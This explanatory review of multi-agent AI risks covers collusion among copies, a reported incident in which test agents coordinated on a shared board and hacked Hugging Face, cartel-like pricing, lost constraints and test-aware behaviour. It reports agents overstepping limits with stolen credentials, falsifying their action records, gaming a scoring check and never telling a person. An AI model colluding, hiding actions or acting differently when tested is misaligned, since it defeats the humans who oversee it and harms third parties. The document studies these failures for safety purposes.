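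Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, rejects this. If twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect people to stop them. Each could model how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. People couldn't take part, because they can't model the AIs well enough to know which promises to believe. If they could, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need many to watch one another. In terms of the formula above, the AIs would bring q close to zero by going ahead with a plot only when they predicted that none of them would reveal it, so adding more AIs would achieve little.

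AIs with unrelated goals can have reason to side with one another against people, because unrelated goals are not opposite goals. Suppose two AIs each want control of the future, which is worth 1 to the AI that gets it and 0 to the other, and people may switch both off, which is worth 0 to each. If the AIs overpower people together and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, which is better than being switched off. The coin toss would be no better only if each AI would lose at least as much from the other's victory as it would gain from its own. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could give AIs goals so exactly opposed.

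This example leaves out what an AI gains by doing its job honestly. If that is worth 0.2, joining the plot is worthwhile only if the plot has more than a 40% chance of success. A plot among twenty agents, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it, would fall just short of that. Designers can therefore discourage a plot by making honest work more rewarding or exposure more likely, as long as the AIs can't predict one another too well. Much of the disagreement is about how well they can. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to predict one another accurately, while Drexler expects designers to be able to limit what each AI knows about the others.

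Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could protect the world before someone built stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could design defences and test them against simulated attackers, which might be enough if the defenders had a head start. Yudkowsky also thought it was dangerous to have AIs check one another, because detecting deception takes skill at reasoning about minds and lies, which an AI could also use to conspire. He would rather have one AI that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. Using AIs as monitors does carry this risk, but developers in 2026 can hardly avoid it, since general models already reason about deception.

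### Why copies are a special case

Copies of one model can predict one another without great intelligence because they run the same program. Suppose two copies review each other's work, and each can either approve or report it. If both approve, each gets 3 points. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against a stranger, reporting scores higher whatever the stranger does. A copy, however, will probably make the same choice. If the two choices match with probability s, the expected score is 3s for approving and 5(1 − s) + s for reporting, so approving looks better whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

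Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to reason this way, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Either way, if a model tends to approve bad work in a given situation, its copies will tend to as well, and nobody has a reliable way to train a model to treat its copies as strangers.

Drexler advises counting any number of copies as a single source of information. Copies that receive different inputs may still need to exchange messages to coordinate, so limiting communication can help prevent collusion even among copies. Without a shared clock, for example, they can't easily time their actions to coincide.

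### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of copies found an unintended channel between them while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, which they did not intend. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all installed software from the same internal server, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

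OpenAI invited staff from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned in six days at the company. Agents were already leaving messages on the server in late June, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the server with a clean one on July 6 and restarted the work on July 7. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages again.

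The most important message board began late on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Other agents soon found the board, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way past this check. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

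About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it notes on the research so far, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, which could have an "owner" and be subject to a "hold" or a "veto", but the rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead.

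Some experiments were likely to make the agents that ran them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that thought they had already spoiled their chances, and pressed them to volunteer. One agent wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided that the information was worth more to the others. Another ran a dangerous test at a colleague's urging and never returned to the board. But the agent that had invented one such experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

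The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this research. Agents were looking for records of earlier attempts at the test, stored there, that might show how the scoring worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and early the next day it got files out of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined, though some may have joined only briefly. The agents reached private databases and code. On July 12 many of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

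Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or a role in a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Many recognised that the attack was not allowed. One wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

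A few agents held back. One called another agent's work malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second kept using stolen access but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. At least 96 agents also falsified parts of their own action records, apparently in small tests.

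A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and some saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as the authority.

### How far the incident generalises

The conditions were close to ideal for collusion. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They could contact one another freely and see one another's results for days, and an agent that didn't collude could not stop the rest. Only the first condition in Drexler's table worked against collusion, because there were so many agents.

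The number of agents made no visible difference, so a thousand copies of a model that rarely reports its peers shouldn't be counted as a thousand potential whistleblowers. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance of no alerts in about 1,300 transcripts would have been 0.99^1300, or roughly two in a million. These agents must have been much less likely than that to raise an alarm, or their decisions must have been far from independent.

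The agents' interests also coincided, because a general way to cheat would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others or given them an obvious way to report one another. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some settings, which might explain part of their behaviour. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how rival agents, or reviewers told to look for cheating, would behave.

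In economic theory, sellers in a cartel cooperate because each gains from it and fears punishment. Agents on the message board usually shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding. The agents also understood messages that seemed too short for anyone else to understand, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. Copies may not need the elaborate bargaining that Yudkowsky describes.

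The group was still less effective than its size suggests. It never found a general way to fool the scoring program, and it never corrected its false belief that the agents needed one. The agents were mostly trying to fool a program, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. The agents colluded to break rules and seriously harmed another company, but they were not planning to escape human control.

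The evidence has limits too. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had agreed with the company to answer only seven questions. They couldn't run the main model, and they estimate that their data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

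Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI review was even more lenient, suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they are not confident they would have detected it. An AI investigator can be too lenient toward agents from its own lineage without any agreement between them.

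### When the agents have rival owners

Sellers competing for the same customers have a reason to undercut one another, so pricing experiments come closer to testing whether rivalry prevents collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to cooperation.

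Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same kind of market. They ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents could see recent results and leave themselves short notes, but could not talk to each other. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although nobody had mentioned cooperation. Seemingly harmless changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose, and the agents' notes showed concern about avoiding price wars. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion even with a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and even when the agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level.

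Keppo and colleagues then varied the sellers. They built their language-model agents on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and compared the prices with the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
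| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning program | 2% to 8% |

These results support much of the theory. Differences in patience, information and basic design weakened collusion, and so did going from three sellers to five. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

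All the language models in that table are closely related. In Lee's market, four sellers ran on inexpensive models from four developers, each set to the lowest level of reasoning its developer allowed. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they were competing.

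Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to open with a high price, and its partners settled a few cents below it and took more of the profit. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A written instruction not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

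Those agents could not send messages. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents could use an optional chat. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels and set minimum prices without being told to.

These are simplified markets, and there is little public data yet on prices set by language models in real ones. But Lee cites a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did.

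Who benefits from collusion matters for AI safety. A cartel harms customers and may break the law, but it makes money for the agents' owners, so the pricing agents were doing much what they had been told to do. The experiments show that having different owners and developers doesn't keep agents in conflict if both sides can gain by cooperating. For example, if two companies' agents audit each other and both companies profit from lenient audits, we shouldn't expect strict ones. The experiments don't show that an agent would betray its own owner to help a rival's agent.

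### Which conditions favour checking

Agents are more likely to collude when they are similar, share a reward, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did, and when a dissenter has no outsider to turn to. Checking is more likely to work when a reviewer gains from finding faults and the author cannot reward or punish the reviewer. Designers can partly arrange this by giving reviewers work from authors they will not meet again and by hiding each side's identity from the other. These measures remove the threat of future retaliation that supports high prices in the pricing experiments.

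The evidence for the other protections is uneven. Adding agents reduced collusion in Keppo and colleagues' markets, where each seller could gain by undercutting, but 1,200 agents with a common goal did not expose one another. Models from different developers are useful reviewers because they may catch different errors, but Lee's results give little reason to assume that they won't cooperate. It makes more sense to give them different goals and information, and then test the particular combination. Isolation is valuable but hard to maintain, and OpenAI's agents rebuilt their channel within a day of the restart.

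A way to report problems may be the easiest protection to add, and the Hugging Face agents didn't have an obvious one. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but this changed nothing because the others could carry on without it. If any agent could have paused the work and called a person, that one refusal might have been enough to stop the attack. Such an option would cause more false alarms, and somebody would have to answer them. The agents would also have to be willing to use it, and the incident gives little reason to assume they would.

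## Does a group of well-behaved agents behave as well as its members?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were breaking rules, but a group can also do harm when each member's work is acceptable. Suppose a bank wants more profit from its loans. One agent lists the average income in each postcode, another works out which customers paid the most in late fees, and a third writes advertisements for the postcodes where those customers live. Each task is ordinary, but together they produce a plan for selling expensive loans to people who struggle to repay them.

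Developers mostly test a model by giving it a whole request and checking its response. In a group, an agent often receives only a fragment of the request, chosen and reworded by another agent, and its output may contribute to a decision it never sees. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will help a group do.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes,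 compared with 2 for a pair without this training.

Conflict arises when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models avoided ruining the resource in only 54% of cases. Agents can cause this kind of failure by serving their owners loyally, since each owner wants more of the resource.

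The third kind is collusion, as in the pricing experiments. Remedies for one kind of failure can worsen another. For example, more communication helps agents with a common goal coordinate, but it also makes it easier for reviewers and authors to collude. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, while conflict and collusion could get worse.

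The bank's agents do not fit neatly into these categories. They share a goal and achieve it, but lose a limit on how they may pursue it. This counts as miscoordination only if the limit is part of the goal.

### One agent against an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested this kind of failure directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an AI organisation running on the same model.

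In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business plan. Shen and colleagues based each task on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so the most profitable plan tended to resemble conduct that a regulator had alleged was illegal. In the organisation, agents playing managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one playing a communications director wrote the plan. The single agent was given the list of roles and told to imagine their discussion, which made the comparison fairer.

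Seven AI models from different companies scored each plan from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria were adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The ethics score therefore measures how well a plan fits that document, and the researchers don't claim it measures ethics more broadly.

The other two tasks were software projects, which the researchers scored by running the code. One team had to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The ethics score depended on the share of false stories among the 50. The other team had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on the share of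 sepsis cases the system missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap on the consultancy tasks was 2.92 points on the 7-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn high ethics scores. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For example, on a plan to expand a social media app, single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and organisations 3.41.

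AI judges might simply reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out. The crowdworkers did not know which system had written each plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organisations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. This gap is large, though smaller than the one from the AI judges, who gave the same plans 0.42 and 0.85. Only one crowdworker rated each plan, so we can't tell how much they would have disagreed.

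The organisation's structure made little difference. The researchers sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, with different roles and connections, arranged as hierarchies, hubs, flat groups and random networks. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value. The agents' instructions mattered more. Telling even a few agents to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business value. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent, which suggests that much of the loss comes from dividing the work at all.

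### How a constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why, and identified two mechanisms. The first is decomposition, or splitting a task into subtasks. In one task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending within 18 months. The bank noted that lower-income households and some minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, partly through late fees and refinancing. A single agent saw the profit goal and the customer information together, refused to target vulnerable people, and proposed fairer products instead. Its plan scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business.

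In an organisation, different agents handle different parts of a request. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering ethics. Their instructions did not include the ethical constraint, and a forecast of fee income looks harmless by itself. The final plan targeted areas where households earned less than $45,000 and offered loans designed around 18-month refinancing cycles. The agents' ethical concerns apparently survived only as a recommendation to keep records for defending the scheme to regulators. The plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

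In one news team, one agent's documentation described a system that would minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False stories made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. That ranking would make sense in a queue for human moderators, who should see the worst articles first, so this may have been a mix-up rather than a decision to chase views. Shen and colleagues blame the division of labour, because neither agent could see the other's work.

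Such losses can build up quickly. If a constraint survives each handoff from one agent to the next with probability 0.9, it survives five handoffs with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. If the probability per handoff is 0.99, it survives all five 95% of the time. When a manager instructs eight workers at once and each receives the constraint with probability 0.9, the chance that all eight receive it is 0.9^8, or 43%. These figures assume that losses are independent and that no later agent restores a dropped constraint.

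Measured losses can be much larger. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took cases where a reviewer had correctly found a reason to block an action, such as a missing approval for sending a document outside the company, and varied the note to the next agent. When the note kept the full restriction, no agent took the forbidden action. A light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of cases, but no agent acted wrongly as a result. An ordinary handoff weakened it every time, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 54% of cases.

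The notes often still mentioned the missing approval. One note called it a formality that could be completed later, and the next agent acknowledged that it was missing but asked to send the document anyway. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift", in which a rule remains in the record but no longer governs the action. Checking that the rule's wording is still there would therefore not reveal the problem.

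The experiment used invented tasks, and the agent that acted had to rely on the note because it couldn't see the full policy, so real teams may fail less often. But *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of financial rules, where the loss of policy facts rose from 0% when one agent did the work to 85% when an agent delegated to subagents.

Better handoffs can prevent much of this. Sun and colleagues restored four details to a set of damaged notes: that the action must stop, what condition was unmet, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. Telling the final agent to check its authorisation, without repairing the notes, reduced them to 1.6%. In the calculation above, if the fifth agent read the original request instead of a fifth-hand summary, its chance of having the constraint would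 be 90% rather than 59%. But every agent would then have more to read, which gives up part of the benefit of splitting the work.

### Why objections and reviews failed

Shen and colleagues' second mechanism is failed correction. Some agents in the consultancy emailed objections to unethical plans, but their colleagues ignored the emails, carried on with their own subtasks, and then stopped writing to the objectors. The agent that assembled the final plan therefore heard mostly from those who had cooperated. When an agent working alone refuses, the work stops, but in an organisation, as in the Hugging Face attack, the others can go on without it.

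To be helpful, agents also softened their objections. When one proposed something unethical, others tended to add warnings to the proposal instead of rejecting it.

The software teams' formal approval step did not work much better. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method itself, so the two did not share a blind spot, yet it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumed ethics was someone else's responsibility, as people in human firms do.

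This explanation comes from reading transcripts. The experiment shows that organisations behaved worse, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap each mechanism caused.

### When groups do no worse

When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis treatment. It stayed at 0.14 on news recommendation, because the newer model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount.

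Better training of individual agents can therefore carry over to a group, though not reliably. Where the ethics gap closed, the organisations also lost most of their advantage on business goals, which suggests that some of it had come from ignoring the rules. On two consultancy tasks, about a car factory and an election, Opus 4.5 organisations still produced a few plans with very low ethics scores. The averages hide these plans, which matter more than the average when a single failure is enough to cause harm.

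Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, while OpenAI's models showed little or none. The OpenAI results offer limited reassurance. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its organisations had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini's organisations were often ineffective because the agents failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, organisations did worse than single agents in only some scenarios.

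Delegation can make a system safer. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 harmful tasks, such as planning a cyberattack. Each model worked first alone, then as a manager that could delegate to a worker running on the same model.

| Model | Working alone, fully complied | Manager passed on the harmful request | Worker fully carried out its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
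| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 31% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 65% | 78% |

Claude became safer because a harmful request had to get past two agents that might refuse it. DeepSeek became much less safe because its managers passed on most harmful requests intact and its workers usually obeyed. GPT-5 and Gemini are harder to judge because their managers usually removed the harmful part before delegating, and the last column counts workers that completed their instructions even if those instructions had become harmless. Ying and colleagues think much of the harm survived the rewording. The managers in their experiment were also under pressure to finish the task, which may account for some of the increases.

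Debate among agents has had mixed results too. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had models criticise one another's answers to find unsafe ones. The debates substantially reduced unsafe answers, and giving the models a memory of earlier lessons reduced them further. Shen and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, were checking whether a piece of software was ready.

Unguided discussion among copies of one model can make their answers less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies of a small model answered 20.7% of hard mathematics problems correctly after debating them, compared with 48.3% when each copy corrected its own work alone. This measures accuracy rather than conduct. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in moral dilemmas, every model tested found directly harming one person to help several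 others more acceptable in a group than alone. People disagree about whether that is worse conduct, but testing each model alone would not have revealed the change.

### Populations that turn unsafe

Agents can also influence one another without belonging to the same organisation, for example by reading one another's posts. A population could then become unsafe even if every member passes its tests, because members respond to one another as well as to their training.

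De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it which side every other agent supported, and asked it to choose. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports option B to 1 if everyone supports option A. The chance that an agent chooses A closely followed the formula

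P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own preference for A. Opinion settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)], because each agent's choice then reproduces the existing balance.

For example, let β = 2 and h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, each agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and support for A grows to nearly 99%. If the same group starts with a large majority for B, it settles with more than 96% supporting B, although its members still lean towards A. The group no longer gets stuck on B if h is above about 0.27, where agents in an evenly divided group choose A at least 74% of the time. Agents with a mild preference for the right answer can therefore pass when tested one at a time, yet settle on the wrong answer as a group.

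More than 60% of the opinion pairs for one Google model, Gemma 3 27B, fell in the range where this trap exists. In one case, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after those agents were removed. The preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels was strong enough that groups returned to it after similar attacks. "Misaligned" here means only that a group ended up opposing its own initial preference. The agents had no evidence to weigh, no memory and nothing at stake.

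Interaction can also create a preference that individuals lack. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Four models had nearly the same individual tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of agents running two of the models settled on "her", while groups running the other two settled on "his". Such outcomes were more certain in larger groups, so a trial with a few agents may not predict what thousands will do.

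Other populations recover once attackers are removed. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and were rewarded for agreeing. An agent on its own judged two of the alerts almost identically, but the group's dismissal rates for them differed by 28 percentage points. The researchers then replaced some agents with attackers that always chose to dismiss. When the attackers were removed, the group returned to roughly its earlier behaviour, even after 30 rounds of pressure.

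The two theories agree about when recovery should happen. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group can get stuck only if β is above 1, which means that a small shift in the group's opinion can cause a larger shift in its members' choices. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the corresponding number for their agents was at most 0.90, though the uncertainty range included 1.

They also used records of the group's normal behaviour to predict how far two, four or five attackers would move it, and each prediction was within one percentage point of the result. Developers who test agents together could therefore learn something about a group's weaknesses before anyone attacks it. The method has worked on groups of up to 48 agents, all running on one small model. A group of agents from several companies would be harder to test, because no single developer could run all of them.

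## Which failures can AI institutions suffer that human institutions do not?

Human companies also lose rules in handoffs between employees, and their managers also ignore colleagues who object, yet the companies still function with unreliable members. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, attributes this to structure. Human institutions keep information in separate compartments and assign some people to challenge others, which limits the harm one bad member can do. Waites thinks groups of AI agents should copy this model.

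Human institutions rely on some facts about people that nobody had to design. People differ, so a lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next. They can refuse an order, report it to the police or resign. They can lose their jobs or go to prison. Nobody can copy a corrupt official into every office. These protections may all be missing from an AI institution, meaning a company, ministry, army or other lasting body in which AI agents do most of the work.

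| | Failure | What changes with AI | Could a single centralised AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with human institutions | Nobody takes responsibility for the whole | Little | Yes, if its copies divide the work |
| | Information doesn't reach those who need it | Little | Yes, but less if one agent sees the whole job |
| | Members don't check one another's work | Every agent may skip the same check | Yes |
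| Familiar but worse with AI | Work outruns human review | Agents act in seconds and in huge numbers | Yes |
| | Members behave better when they suspect a test | All copies may notice the same clues | Yes |
| | Harmful instructions spread | One message may fool every copy | Yes, among its copies |
| New in kind | One flaw or hidden loyalty fills every post | Copies share whatever training left in the model | Yes, in its worst form |
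| | Nobody can refuse an illegal order | Owners can train or choose obedient agents | Yes |
| | Members have nothing to lose | Punishment may not deter them | Yes |
| | Traits pass through unrelated training data | Filtering the data may not stop them | Yes, from one version to the next |

### How much is new?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied why teams of agents often do barely better than one agent. They ran seven popular systems for building such teams on more than 200 tasks and, with the help of six expert annotators, sorted the failures into 14 types. The failures came from poor design or instructions, breakdowns between agents, or poor checking of the finished work. For example, an agent might ignore another agent's message, withhold something another agent needs, or declare a job finished too early.

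Cemri and colleagues argue that organisational design matters more than the model, so a better model alone will not fix these failures. But Shen and colleagues found that on some tasks a newer model improved conduct much more than any change of structure did.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses the same taxonomy to make the best case that little about these failures is new. Any group with a goal has to divide the work, decide who does what, get members to do it and give them the information they need. The paper reports that the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams fit "almost perfectly" into these problems, which researchers have studied in human organisations for a century.

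The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the categories are very broad. An employee who leaves early and an army of identical double agents both count as members who don't do what the organisation wants, but the same remedies may not work on both. The working paper leaves open which solutions suit AI agents. The records also come from teams that were trying to finish ordinary tasks, so they were very unlikely to include a coup.

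The 14 types also leave out some ordinary failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares them with 65 types of its own. Of the failures it collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14. When the researchers judged 50 of these failures one by one, 78% had no counterpart, compared with 66% of the same 50 when matched by type. The two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. Many of the failures without a counterpart are probably plain software faults, which a theory of organisations doesn't need to explain.

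Practical experience gives the INSEAD argument more support. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) compare Anthropic's advice on running teams of research agents with classic management texts. In both, a manager should state a clear objective, specify the output and set boundaries. Anthropic also found that teams do badly when every member needs the same context, much as human teams slow down when a job needs constant discussion. Schneier and Sanders suggest that the likeness may come from training models on human feedback. Their evidence mostly concerns getting work done, though, and an efficient firm can still do harm.

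### Everyone skips the same check

In Schneier and Sanders's examples, each company owns all its agents. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations and can't see one another's files. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service, auctions and contract negotiations. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

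Many of the failures would be familiar in any large firm. Agents often didn't contact colleagues unless the task named the person who held a missing document. One legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" although a colleague it had never contacted had it. Others handed in the final work before the colleagues they had asked for help replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. Price ceilings and approval rules sometimes changed or disappeared when one agent delegated to another.

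Poor checking was universal. Agents sometimes repeated one another's calculations, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another's factual claim against a source, so such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member. In one run, an agent wrote that four news outlets agreed, with "zero contradictions", based on text that another agent had quoted to it.

The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how often people would have checked. But human offices usually contain a few suspicious people, and the agents never checked in 2,500 runs, which suggests that they share a habit of not checking. This failure is easy to reduce, because the software that carries the messages can do the checking, or an instruction can require it. It is harder to notice which other checks every agent skips.

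### Familiar failures that get worse

Human reviewers already struggle to keep up with large organisations. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could overload their overseers before anyone has time to intervene, and that the agents' messages could drift into forms people can't read. Reading the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes project at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, so OpenAI would have needed about 85 people reading without a break to keep up.

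Reviewers can read a sample instead. If they read a random 1% of messages, they have a 63% chance of seeing a problem that shows up in 100 messages, but only a 1% chance if it shows up in a single message. Sampling is therefore much better at catching repeated misconduct than a single disastrous decision. AI reviewers can read everything, but they may share the agents' blind spots. Some protections don't require anyone to read faster, such as a delay before any action that people can't undo, though competition gives companies a reason to remove it.

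Members of human institutions also behave better when they know someone is watching, as factory staff do before an inspection. But an employer learns about a worker over years, partly from colleagues who see the worker on ordinary days. A developer may release a million copies of a model based largely on tests done beforehand.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models. If the model passes, that chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 18% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%. Repeating the test may not help much, because every copy of the model can detect the same clues.

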